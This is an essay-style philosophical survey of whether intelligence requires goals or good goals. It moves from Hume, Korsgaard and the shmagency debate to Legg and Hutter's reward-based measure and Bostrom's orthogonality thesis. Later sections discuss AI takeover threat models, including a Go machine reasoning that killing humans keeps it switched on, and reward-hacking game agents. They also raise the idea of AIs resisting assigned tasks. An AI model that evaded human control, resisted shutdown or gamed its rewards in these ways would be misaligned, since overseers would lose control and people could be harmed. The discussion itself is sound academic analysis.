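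An opponent might answer that reason discovers truths about right and wrong as it discovers truths about triangles. Hume replies that knowing virtue is different from conforming the will to it, so the opponent must also show that these truths would move every rational mind that knew them. This is a hard challenge for the true-good claim. Aquinas could say that a poisoner who knows that murder is wrong has failed to apply this knowledge to the case in hand, but Hume's poisoner might apply it correctly and still not care.

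If Hume is right, reason is compatible with any final end, which is half of the neutral view. But he also thinks that nobody acts on reasoning without some passion, so he agrees with Aristotle that reason needs an end to produce action. Hume lists a "general appetite to good" among the calm passions, so he can accept that people often want things because they are good. But he counts this appetite as a passion and not as part of reason, so a reasoner might lack it.

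### The man who turns on radios

Many of Hume's modern followers claim, as he did not, that desires give people *reasons* to act as well as moving them. In 1993 Warren Quinn published a case that tests this idea. He imagined being in a strange state that disposes him to turn on any radio he sees turned off, though he doesn't want to hear music, news or anything else. The state consists only of this disposition, and Quinn could not see how it gave him even a weak reason to turn on a radio. It might explain why he did so without making the act sensible.

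The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a desire is just a state that combines with beliefs to produce action.
2. Then the man desires to turn on radios.
3. If desires give reasons, he has some reason to turn them on.
4. He has no such reason.
5. So either desires do not give reasons, or a desire is more than a state that produces action.

In *Affective Experience, Desire, and Reasons for Action*, Smithies and Weiss add details to show that this is not a reflex. The man will go into a room because he thinks there are radios in it, but not if he thinks someone has wired them to explosives. Smithies and Weiss also defend the fourth step, for which Quinn relied on intuition. If the man stopped to ask why he was doing this, he would find that he doesn't enjoy it and that it benefits nobody. He would know of the disposition only from watching himself, and the mere fact that he keeps doing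 something doesn't count in its favour. It would be rational for him to conclude that he has no reason to do it. Smithies and Weiss hold that people have a reason, in the sense that bears on what is rational for them, only if they could rationally believe on reflection that they have it.

Smithies and Weiss think the man who turns on radios lacks feeling. Their view differs from a natural diagnosis, that he sees nothing good about turning them on. Someone who wants to see a friend is disposed to feel attracted to the prospect, and on their view this attraction gives the person a reason. They leave open whether a feeling of attraction represents its object as good or is simply a positive way of representing it.

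Their diagnosis makes the case much less damaging to Hume, who held that passions begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain and never said that a bare disposition was a passion. The diagnosis also doesn't rule out bad ends, because a poisoner who feels attracted to the killing would have some reason to carry it out, though perhaps a much weaker one than the reasons against it.

The radio man is also a problem for the apparent-good claim. He finds radios, plans routes to them and avoids explosives without seeing anything good in what he is after. If he has an end, he seems to be an intelligent being whose end does not appear good to him. A defender of the claim could reply that he has no end, only a compulsion that his intelligence serves. But the defender would then need a test for having an end other than flexible, well-informed pursuit, and requiring that the end appear good would assume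 the point in dispute.

### Can anyone fail to take the means?

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, attacks a more modest part of the instrumental view. Most philosophers agree that practical reason requires people to take the means to their ends, and argue only about whether it requires anything else. She thinks that this rule cannot stand alone. Her argument against the Humean version is roughly this:

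1. A rule can guide people only if they are able to break it.
2. Suppose that a person's end is whatever most strongly moves that person.
3. A woman knows that she will lose a tooth unless she sees a dentist, and out of fear she cancels the appointment. Avoiding the dentist moves her more strongly than keeping the tooth.
4. So avoiding the dentist is her end, and she has taken the means to it. Apart from mistakes about what the means are, nobody could ever break the rule.
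5. For her to have broken it, keeping the tooth must have a claim on her even while the fear is moving her more.
6. So there can be no requirement to take the means to an end unless there are also requirements about which ends to have.

Korsgaard also criticises rationalists, who treat the rule about means as a truth that reason discovers, for failing to explain why knowing this truth would move anyone. Hume put the same challenge to believers in moral truths. She thinks both this rule and the rules of morality get their authority from the agent's autonomy, or power to govern herself.

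Hume could accept the argument and draw the opposite conclusion. He never says that people ought to take the means to their ends. When someone chooses means that won't work, Hume faults their belief about causes, and he says that calling the action unreasonable is "figurative and improper". So he can agree that the two kinds of requirement either both hold or both fail, and say that both fail. But then he can't call the woman irrational, since she has no false belief. Mason (2005), in *Hume and Humeans on Practical Reason*, distinguishes two trends in the literature on Hume, one of which uses him to defend a general theory of reasons for acting. Korsgaard's objection is a bigger problem for that theory than for Hume.

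James Dreier, a Humean whose reply appeared in the same 1997 volume, accepts the rule that we should take the means to our ends, but argues that its authority cannot come from a desire. Suppose a man is cold, wants to be warm, and knows that shutting the window would warm him, but is not moved to shut it. Suppose we then give him a further desire, to take the means to his ends. He knows that shutting the window would satisfy this desire too, but he is still not moved, because he lacks the capacity to be moved by what he knows about means. Without that capacity, no reason of any kind could get him to act on his desires. So the rule applies to agents whatever they want. Dreier considers this a special case and a small concession, because the rule does not direct anyone to any particular end.

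Dreier makes a good case that a Humean can accept one requirement that doesn't depend on desire without accepting any required ends. He does not quite answer the point about error, since Korsgaard can say that a man who is not moved at all to get warm does not have getting warm as his end. The Humean should reject the second step of her argument. The woman who cancels her appointment may lie awake worrying about the tooth, ask friends about gentler dentists and regret the call as soon as she has made it. These are signs that she wants to keep the tooth, even though she cancelled. But she also wants to avoid the dentist, and the Humean still has to say which of these desires the rule requires her to act on.

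Wallace (2001) offers an answer that non-Humeans can accept. He argues that, in action, the counterpart of belief is choice or decision, not desire, and that people can decide on something without endorsing it as good. If the woman has decided to keep her tooth and has not changed her mind, she is failing by the standard of her own decision. This holds whether or not she ought to keep it, or even thinks it worth keeping. Someone who has decided to poison a person but keeps putting off buying the poison fails in the same way.

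Korsgaard's argument shows that having an end must be more than being pushed towards it, an important correction to a crude version of the instrumental view. But committing to an end seems enough to make failure possible, and people can commit themselves to almost anything. The argument also concerns a requirement to *take* means, whereas intelligence may lie in *finding* them. The pharmacologist who wants nothing can work out which dose would stop a heart without being required to give it or withhold it.

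### Norms from the nature of action

Korsgaard later tried to derive the requirements everyone is under from what action is, a strategy called constitutivism. Katsafanas's *Constitutivism* traces it to a dilemma from the 1970s. J. L. Mackie thought an objective good would need "to-be-pursuedness" built into it, so that anyone acquainted with it would seek it, and he found this very mysterious. Bernard Williams tied a person's reasons to the motives they already have or could reach from those by sound deliberation. This removes the mystery, but it implies that a murderer with no such motive to stop has no reason to stop. Constitutivists look for an aim or principle present in every action. Anyone who acts would already be committed to it, which would guarantee the link between the norm and the will that Hume demanded.

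Korsgaard's constitutive principle is the categorical imperative, Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could will everyone to follow. In Katsafanas's summary, her argument has five steps:

1. An action is a movement that we can attribute to the whole agent and not just to some part of the agent. A sneeze, for example, is not an action.
2. We can attribute a movement to the whole agent only if the agent acts on a normative principle.
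3. Some principles unify an agent more than others do.
4. Only the categorical imperative unifies an agent fully.
5. So the categorical imperative is the constitutive principle of action.

Korsgaard calls this unifying work "self-constitution" because she thinks people make themselves into agents by acting. The third step allows for bad actions. A tyrant's orders would still be actions, but defective ones, much as a badly built house is still a house.

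Velleman starts from the fact that people normally know what they are doing without observing themselves. A woman walking to the station doesn't have to look at the street signs to find out that she is going there. He explains this by a standing desire for self-understanding, which inclines people to do what they already expect themselves to do. On his account, action therefore aims at intelligibility, or making sense to the person who acts.

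Both theories still have to explain how the constitutive feature gives people reasons. For aims, Katsafanas proposes that anyone who has an aim has some reason to achieve it. One objection is that this gives a would-be murderer a reason to murder. He answers that constitutivists need only the weaker principle that rationality requires people either to give up an aim or to take the necessary means to it. The would-be murderer can satisfy this by giving up the aim of murder. Nobody can give up a constitutive aim and go on acting, so rationality requires anyone who acts to take the necessary means to that aim.

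It is harder to show that action has such an aim. Katsafanas argues that Korsgaard and Velleman both start from accounts of action that nearly everyone accepts, then rely on much more controversial ones. The objection is plausible for Korsgaard's fourth step. A poisoner who has arranged his whole life around one killing, and feels no doubt about it, seems as unified as anyone. Korsgaard would have to say that his unity is only apparent, and it is hard to see how that could follow just from the idea that an action belongs to the whole agent. It is also a little discouraging that Katsafanas uses the same method and arrives at different aims again, stable approval of one's own action and the overcoming of challenges.

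The two theories would also support different claims about ends. If Korsgaard is right, bad ends make someone a worse agent, which is close to the true-good claim. Velleman's aim is much less demanding. A poisoner who thinks of himself as ruthless may find the killing intelligible, so Velleman's theory gives everyone who acts an end, but not necessarily a good one. According to Katsafanas, Velleman does not expect to derive most of morality from this aim.

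### Agents and shmagents

David Enoch objected in "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) that no theory of this sort could succeed, even if its account of action were correct. Suppose you are playing chess in a building that is about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the best move, but you should stop playing and get out. The standards of chess matter to you only if you have a reason to play, and Enoch thinks the same is true of the standards of agency. He imagines someone who accepts everything Korsgaard says about action but is content to be a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without the aim of self-constitution. If shmagents ask why they should be agents instead, the constitutivist seems to have no answer, because reasons drawn from the nature of agency apply only to agents.

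Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. It has the largest jurisdiction, since people act as agents when they play chess, give it up or take up draughts. It is also closed under reflection. A chess player can step back from the game to ask whether it is worth playing, but someone who asks whether there is any reason to be an agent is already exercising agency by asking for reasons and weighing them. So the shmagent's challenge undermines itself. Ferrero allows that there could be beings that really are indifferent to agency, but if one of them made sounds like Enoch's speech, it would no more be raising a challenge than a parrot would.

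Enoch also suggested that a person might be stuck in agency and take part only half-heartedly, without accepting its aims. Ferrero compares this with someone moving chess pieces at gunpoint, who may make every move a real player would but is only pretending to play. But pretending is itself an intentional action, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

Enoch answered in a second paper that we cannot infer "you should do this" from "you cannot help doing this". Leffler (2019) points out in *New Shmagency Worries* that this misses Ferrero's argument, which uses inescapability only to show that nobody can raise the challenge from outside. The constitutivist must then explain in some other way why the standards of agency have authority.

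Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, tries to provide that explanation and thinks it was a mistake from the start to call agency inescapable, since people escape it whenever they fall asleep. Escaping it deliberately does take an action, but a person also has to act inside an office to leave it, and that doesn't make the office a prison.

Silverstein distinguishes an agent's question about whether to go on being an agent from the question of whether a *non-agent* has a reason to become one. The first is an ordinary question, such as whether to take a nap, have a third martini or choose a general anaesthetic over a local one. The standards of agency can answer it, and they keep their authority even if the answer is sometimes to stop being an agent for a while. Silverstein thinks the second question makes no sense, because only something that can act for reasons can have reasons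 to act. A sleeper, for example, does not wake up in the morning for a reason. Enoch might say that shmagents have reasons for shmactions, but this would not show that such reasons exist, just as saying that rocks perform "ractions" would not show that there are reasons for raction. On Silverstein's view, to be a reason for action just is to be related in the right way to action's constitutive aim, so there is no further question about why agents should care.

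This is a good reply to Enoch if he grants the constitutivist's account of action. But the reply depends entirely on that account, and Leffler uses this to revive the objection. He imagines Martians whose behaviour comes from ordinary beliefs and desires. They are intelligent and knowledgeable, weigh facts for and against what they might do, and can say why they did it. But the categorical imperative plays no part in their psychology, so by Korsgaard's account they are not agents and have no reasons. Yet they seem to have reasons just as we do, and they could wonder whether to become more like us. Leffler says one could call what they have "shmeasons", but these would have the same role and force as reasons.

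Ferrero had anticipated something like this. He distinguishes the general concept of agency, which involves choosing for reasons among alternatives, from particular conceptions of it, such as Korsgaard's. A shmagent who deliberates and chooses is an agent in the general sense, and is objecting that Korsgaard has described agency wrongly. Leffler's Martians seem to be agents in this sense too. If so, they are a serious problem for Korsgaard's theory, but they don't settle whether choosing for reasons always involves some thinner aim. A thinner aim is easier to defend and excludes fewer ends.

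### The same ability under another name

A critic can make Enoch's move against any definition of intelligence that includes ends. Suppose someone says that the pharmacologist who wants nothing is not intelligent, because intelligence requires an end. The critic can reply that the pharmacologist is "shmintelligent", meaning able to notice the same evidence, draw the same conclusions and understand the same explanations as an intelligent person, but without any end. What has the defender of the some-end claim lost by this?

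Ferrero's reply does little to help the defender of the some-end claim. Perhaps anyone who asks "Why should I be intelligent and not just shmintelligent?" is inquiring, and so has an end, but the pharmacologist need not ask anything. Constitutivists can ignore beings that never raise a challenge, because they are asking which norms bind those who reason about what to do. But the some-end claim is about every possible intelligent being, so a being that never asks the question can still be a counterexample.

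Ferrero also argues that the concept of agency is indispensable, because replacing it would mean replacing choice, intention and autonomy too, and we cannot imagine what the substitutes would be like. Replacing the concept of intelligence would be less drastic. "Able to draw conclusions from evidence" is an ordinary description that people can use without deciding whether the thing has ends.

Silverstein compares shmagency to "shmess", a game that is just like chess except that it has no pieces, no board and different rules. If the rest of intelligence depends on having ends, then taking away the ends leaves nothing similar behind, and "shmintelligence" refers to nothing. A critic of the view that intelligence requires ends therefore has to describe the supposed ability in enough detail to make it believable, as Leffler does with his Martians, while a defender has to explain what would be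 missing without ends, and why.

The dispute is merely verbal when the two sides agree about all of this and differ only over whether to call it intelligence. Both might think, for example, that the pharmacologist is possible, and that such a person could follow a proof and explain a fever but would never set out to test a drug. We can test whether their dispute is verbal by forbidding them the word "intelligence" and seeing whether they still disagree about anything. If they don't, a dictionary or a convention could settle the matter, and the some-end claim is a decision about how to use the word.

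If one side says that a being must want something in order to follow a proof, the two sides would still disagree even if they stopped using the word "intelligence", because they disagree about what thinking depends on.

The same test works for the true-good claim. If "fully intelligent" is only a compliment that implies good ends, the critic can call the poisoner "fully clever" instead, and no disagreement remains. But if the defender thinks that better thinking would correct the poisoner's ends, the two sides will still disagree about whether longer, more careful thinking would change those ends, whatever they call the ability.

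It is a mistake to defend the claim that intelligence requires good ends as a definition and then use it as a prediction about how people will behave. We can define intelligence to include good ends, so that a skilled poisoner doesn't count as intelligent. But the definition doesn't make the poisoner's plan any less effective, so we can't infer from it that anyone able to plan a perfect murder will be too intelligent to commit it.

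## Goals in definitions and measures of intelligence

Researchers in artificial intelligence often define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, without requiring the goals to be good. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Legg and Hutter drew on about seventy earlier definitions to form their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

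Many earlier definitions do not mention goals. The psychologist W. F. Dearborn, for instance, called intelligence "the capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Legg and Hutter argue that talk of profit or success implies some goal, and they leave open what the goal is.

That argument does not cover every definition Legg and Hutter discuss. L. M. Terman called intelligence the ability to think abstractly, and V. A. C. Henmon called it the capacity for knowledge plus the knowledge someone already has. The pharmacologist who wants nothing satisfies both definitions. Legg and Hutter object that Terman's only moves the problem to defining abstract thinking, and that Henmon's might make a library intelligent. They would count information as knowledge only if it is usable for some purpose. This is a fair point about libraries, but the pharmacologist's information would still count as knowledge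 because it is usable for many purposes, even if the pharmacologist has no purpose in mind.

### Measuring intelligence by reward

To turn their definition into a measure, Legg and Hutter describe an agent that takes turns with an environment. In each round the agent receives an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and responds with an action. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

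where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. Formally, it is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action, given everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, which is a similar rule for observations and rewards.
- E is the set of all environments whose probabilities a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
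- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in the environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight.

Simple environments count for more because Legg and Hutter think that an intelligent being prefers the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits all four numbers and gives 58 next. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, since no program can work out K for every environment. Legg and Hutter offer their measure as a definition rather than a practical test.

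A toy version with only two environments is easy to calculate. Each environment lasts ten rounds, and the agent presses Left or Right in each round. Environment A has a complexity of 3 bits and gives a reward of 0.1 for each Left. Environment B has a complexity of 4 bits and gives a reward of 0.1 for each Right. The agent isn't told which environment it is in.

| Agent | Reward in A (weight 1/8) | Reward in B (weight 1/16) | Score |
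|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses Left | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Always presses Right | 0 | 1 | 0.063 |
| Tries Left, then switches if unpaid | 1 | 0.9 | 0.181 |

The agent in the last row is a simple learner. In B it earns nothing in the first round and 0.1 in each of the other nine, so its score is 1/8 × 1 + 1/16 × 0.9 = 0.181.

Without rewards, V would have no value and there would be no score. But the formula does not favour any particular kind of reward. Pressing Left might cure a patient and pressing Right might kill one. If we swapped the rewards, so that the simpler environment rewarded killing, the score of the agent that always presses Left would fall from 0.125 to 0.063, while the learner's would fall only from 0.181 to 0.175. A poisoner who could do nothing but poison would get a low score for being narrow, not for being wicked. Legg and Hutter say that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer,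 would also score very low, because it could only play chess.

It is less clear that an agent needs a goal of its own to get a score. The agent that always presses Left ignores its rewards and still scores 0.125. The reward is a standard for judging what the agent does, and, as with addition, something can meet a standard without trying to. A brilliant person could also fail to meet it because she didn't care about the payments. If she pressed the buttons at random, she would average 0.094, less than the agent that never learns.

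Legg and Hutter avoid this problem by assuming that the agent's goal is to get as much reward as possible. They admit that an agent without any objective might be intelligent "in an abstract sense", but say its intelligence would be "unobservable" and have no practical consequence. That is a sensible reason for an engineer to ignore such an agent, but it does not show that the agent is impossible. So the fact that a leading definition mentions goals does not support the some-end claim.

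*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a measure of intelligence that can be used without specifying a goal. It is meant to capture the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible. According to the paper, people who judge intelligence informally first dismiss things like rocks and rivers. They then estimate how many different, correct responses something can give across different situations, trying not to count rephrased answers as new ones. This judgement still requires a standard for telling correct responses from incorrect ones. But that standard could be truth, which a thinker can meet without having truth as a goal.

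### What the orthogonality thesis covers

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, as stated in the 2012 paper, holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...", so an agent at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. His examples include an artificial mind whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and one whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips.

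The thesis is about possible agents, so it does not imply that every combination is equally likely or equally easy to build. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated motives, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) states the thesis more cautiously, as the claim that skill at means–ends reasoning does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or the objective moral good. This is weaker than Bostrom's claim. If intelligence limited an agent to three possible final goals, it would still not guarantee any one of them, but most points on Bostrom's graph would be empty.

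Bostrom restricts "intelligence" to skill at prediction, planning and means–ends reasoning because he wants to predict what different systems would do. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think being rational includes having sensible preferences. He illustrates the difference between intelligence and rationality in this sense with an imaginary man from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will happen on a Tuesday. Given a choice between a day of agony next Tuesday and a slight headache next Wednesday, he chooses the agony, even though he will mind the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes.

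Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that and asks us to grant only that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. He might be superb at forecasting, scheduling and comparing hospitals, and use these skills to move his suffering to Tuesdays.

The example works well against the idea that strange preferences must come from poor planning, but less well against the view that we have reason to avoid future pain whatever day it falls on. On that view, the man has failed to recognise a reason, and recognising reasons might be part of intelligence in a broader sense. Bostrom's definition leaves this ability out, so the example illustrates the definition but doesn't independently support it.

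Bostrom treats moral knowledge the same way. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understands them is motivated to act on them, he says an agent could be excellent at means–ends reasoning and still lack whatever faculty full understanding requires. He thinks Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone can support the thesis, but the thesis does not depend on it. Even if moral beliefs did motivate an agent, for example, a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them.

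Bostrom's thesis is compatible with the some-end claim, and also with the apparent-good claim as long as counting sand could seem good to somebody. But it conflicts with the true-good claim, because if the highest level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, it can be combined with bad ones, unless all the bad goals are among the exceptions. The two conflict only if "intelligence" means the same thing in both. Someone who thinks full intelligence includes more than prediction and planning can accept the thesis about those skills, much as Aristotle could accept it about cleverness.

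### Armstrong's defence

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Like Bostrom, he excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of becoming much less efficient. He also excludes goals too complicated to use, since an agent that took twenty years to check what its goal was could not do much to achieve it. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining final goals.

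Armstrong assumes that these agents have goals of some kind, so he defends only half of the neutral view. On his working definition, an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever happens, making ice cream is one of its goals. Armstrong calls this definition informal, and it seems too broad, since it would also give a goal to a marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl wherever it starts.

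He begins by noting that great scientists have had very different characters. Darwin was humane, for example, and Newton was vindictive. This is weak evidence, as he seems to recognise, because a defender of the true-good claim could say that Newton's intelligence was incomplete.

Armstrong's argument about threats is better. Many people would do almost anything at gunpoint, and the threat would not change how intelligent they were. People also do terrible things skilfully for pay, such as organising the transport for a genocide. People can therefore use their intelligence to pursue almost any goal as a means to something else. Armstrong suggests combining the gunman and the victim in one artificial system, in which a simple part checks progress towards some goal and punishes the intelligent part for failing. He thinks an intelligent part resembling a human would soon adopt the goal as its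 own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

Armstrong also imagines an "oracle", a superintelligent machine that accurately answers questions about the world. A less intelligent agent with any goal could ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to, then choose the one that best served its goal. The oracle and the agent together would be a superintelligent system with that goal. Someone who denied that such a system is possible would have to deny either that an oracle could exist or that anyone could use its answers for any purpose they liked.

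Armstrong makes a strong case that superhuman planning could serve almost any end. It is less clear that his combined system counts as one fully intelligent being. If a poisoner hires a brilliant chemist and follows her instructions, we don't say that the poisoner has become brilliant. In Armstrong's system, the part that has the goal is not the part that does most of the thinking. Someone who believes that good thinking improves a person's ends would want to know what happens when the same mind has the goal and does the thinking.

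Armstrong disputes the view that all superintelligent machines would end up with similar goals, pointing out that their designers would try to prevent this. An immoral designer would do everything possible to stop a machine from developing a conscience. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

The forum post *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* complains that Armstrong spends most of his effort arguing against the claim that every superintelligence designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, which is much stronger than his opponents need. The complaint is largely fair, since Armstrong himself says that his argument works less well against the weaker claim that some large categories of goals are out of reach. For the true-good claim, that category would be bad goals. The post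 also points out that Armstrong's wording could mean either that very few pairings of high intelligence and motivation are impossible, or that high intelligence is about equally likely to occur with any motivation. His arguments concern whether such pairings are possible, and they give little reason to think that all of them are equally likely.

### Could an intelligent being question its goal?

Bostrom and Armstrong both discuss the thesis because it is part of an argument about the dangers of AI. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out that argument as follows:

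1. There is a real chance that AI will become superintelligent, and people could not control it if it did.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses a risk to the existence of humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. A machine would need general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, to escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is true of instrumental intelligence, the skill of finding ways to reach a given goal. They argue that a generally intelligent being could also reflect on its goals and revise them, since people sometimes do.

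They compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for the best way to carry out an order, and general intelligence to the commander of an army, who may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. The comparison doesn't quite support their point, because giving up one aim for the sake of victory is still means–ends reasoning. The commander would be reflecting on her final goal only if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

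Müller and Cannon's example of a machine that plays the board game Go is better. People who fear such a machine suppose that it could realise it can't win if someone turns it off, and conclude that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a mind that can work out what is relevant to its goal would never see that thinking about the goal itself is relevant.

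Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts and reject some of them as false. He notes that greater intelligence also makes it harder to believe that the moon is made of green cheese. He argues that for a machine whose only goal is to win at Go, one thing is "better" than another only if it leads to more wins, so the machine would reject the claim that, other things being equal, keeping a promise is better than breaking it.

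Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal but thinks it would rarely change it. Suppose a machine that wants to maximise paperclips considers preserving ecosystems instead. Its only criterion for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching would normally lead to fewer, so it keeps its goal. It would switch if a more powerful machine promised to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips in return and threatened to destroy every paperclip otherwise. But it would do so for the sake of paperclips, so Häggström sees only instrumental intelligence here.

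This reply depends on the assumption that a mind must judge every goal by the final goal it already has. People who ask whether an ambition is worthwhile usually consider more than whether giving it up would help them achieve it. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't simply come to see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that the machine's goal would then have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up, rather than just to maximise them. One could say this about any change of mind, just as an economist can find a utility function that fits any choice. Häggström concedes that his answer is somewhat circular, since it assumes that a mind can have a stable final goal.

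Häggström also says his argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent being could learn them, and anyone who knew them would act on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Some of them have a good deal of support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey cited in Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral internalism, which links sincere moral judgement to motivation.

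Dung argues that even this combination would not make a superintelligence good. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and give sound moral advice, yet feel no inclination to follow any of it. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such a person could exist, but they say that the professor does not sincerely judge that killing is wrong, and is perhaps using the words without meaning them. A superintelligence might likewise say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. Internalism would imply only that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which, as Dung remarks, "is not comforting".

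This is convincing about what such a being could do, but less convincing about whether it would be fully intelligent. On some versions of internalism, the professor lacks the concept of moral wrongness, which sounds like a failure of understanding. Dung thinks the failure has nothing to do with intelligence because it is a lack of motivation. A defender of the true-good claim would answer that nobody can fully understand wrongness without being moved by it. Either way, the professor can plan just as well, so Bostrom's thesis still holds in the sense he gave it.

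### Whether judging goals is part of intelligence

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, question the decision to define intelligence as skill in reaching goals. One could instead count the ability to judge which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence. Agents with this ability could form their own opinions about the tasks people gave them and resist some.

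Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, meaning that, like "health", it both describes and evaluates. They infer that how people define intelligence depends partly on what they value. For example, someone who wants machines to obey will prefer the instrumental definition, while someone who wants them to help people decide what to pursue may prefer a wider one.

The instrumental definition of intelligence is a choice, and Bostrom presents it as one. But a wider definition that included judging goals would not by itself refute the orthogonality thesis, because a being might judge goals very well and still pursue bad ones, as a professor of ethics might. The claim that intelligent beings pursue what is truly good would also need the premise that whoever judges goals well pursues the good ones. And if the choice of definition depends on what people want from machines,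 the claim becomes a proposal about how to use a word.

*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes the two abilities and uses "intelligence" only for the instrumental one. On its account, intelligence is the ability to optimise for a given goal, and wisdom is needed to ask whether the goal is worth optimising for. This resembles Aristotle's distinction between cleverness and practical wisdom. The paper defends separating intelligence from wisdom by arguing that if intelligence implied wisdom, the orthogonality thesis would be false. The inference is sound, but it will not persuade Müller and Cannon, who think the thesis is false of general intelligence.

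### Do some abilities require particular goals?

In Dung's view, an opponent of the thesis needs to show that nobody could have or learn certain problem-solving abilities without specific final goals. This is a better test than asking what the word "intelligence" means, because it examines what thinking depends on.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values and calls scenarios like the paperclip maximiser "highly unrealistic". It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This is plausible for animals, which would waste effort if they learned whatever was in front of them. But the argument is about how intelligence arose on Earth, and an intelligence with a different history might not have the same values. It also gives little support to the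 true-good claim, since a poisoner needs the same things to survive and flourish as a doctor does.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, accepts that strange minds are possible and that intelligence does not imply human morality. It argues only that we should not expect an intelligence that reflects and keeps improving itself to remain bound to a crude goal that emerged in its training. Bostrom's thesis is about what is possible, so it could be true even if the essay is right. The essay's claim matters more for predicting what such a mind would do.

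Dung finds some evidence for the thesis in reinforcement learning, a method of training AI systems by rewarding what they do. Designers can train a system to excel at earning almost any reward, with a few exceptions such as rewards that come too rarely. Some programs trained on video games have learned to collect points by going in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended, which takes considerable skill but serves a pointless end.

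Dung leaves open whether a system could acquire a very broad range of real-world abilities through equally varied rewards. The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters ethically may depend on each other, partly because psychopaths have certain cognitive deficits. If he is right, a mind that ignored other people's interests might also become worse at learning about the world.

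Railton does not claim this of every possible superintelligence. A link in human beings could come from how human brains develop, but the true-good claim needs a link that holds for every possible thinker. Learning an ability also differs from keeping it. A doctor who mastered medicine out of kindness might turn to poisoning years later and would still know which doses are lethal.

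## Cases of ability without motivation

Neurologists have described patients who seem to keep their intelligence after losing much of what normally directs or drives it. If they can still reason well, that is evidence against the some-end claim, the view that having an end is part of intelligence.

### A man who could give good advice

In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case of EVR, a successful accountant. *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man* (Loring and Meador, 2006) recounts his history. When EVR was 35, surgeons removed a large tumour that was pressing on both his frontal lobes. He returned to work after three months but soon left to invest in a building partnership with a colleague their employer had fired, and he lost all his savings. Several employers then dismissed him, mostly for lateness and disorganisation. He divorced twice. Some days he did nothing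 but shave and wash his hair, and he refused to throw away dead houseplants, six broken fans or bags of empty orange juice cans.

Two years after the operation, EVR's verbal IQ was 120 and his performance IQ 108, where the average is 100. He also did very well on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, completing all six stages in only 70 attempts. In this test, people have to work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from feedback on each attempt, and then notice when the rule changes. His moral judgement was also good when tested. When told about a psychiatrist who refused to treat a patient who had resorted to cannibalism to stay alive, he said that the psychiatrist's duty was to treat the patient's illness.

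EVR could say what people should do and then fail to do it himself. He still had ends, such as marrying again and starting a business driving wealthy people around the country in a motor home. But he was bad at pursuing such ends sensibly, so despite his high scores on intelligence tests, he lacked what Aristotle called cleverness. His case is therefore better evidence that these tests don't measure part of practical intelligence than that intelligence can exist without ends.

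### Damasio's explanation

Damasio thought that patients like EVR lacked certain emotional signals. According to his somatic marker hypothesis, people learn to associate possible outcomes with bodily feelings, which then count for or against an option. Someone who hears about a doubtful business deal, for example, might feel uneasy before working out what is wrong with it.

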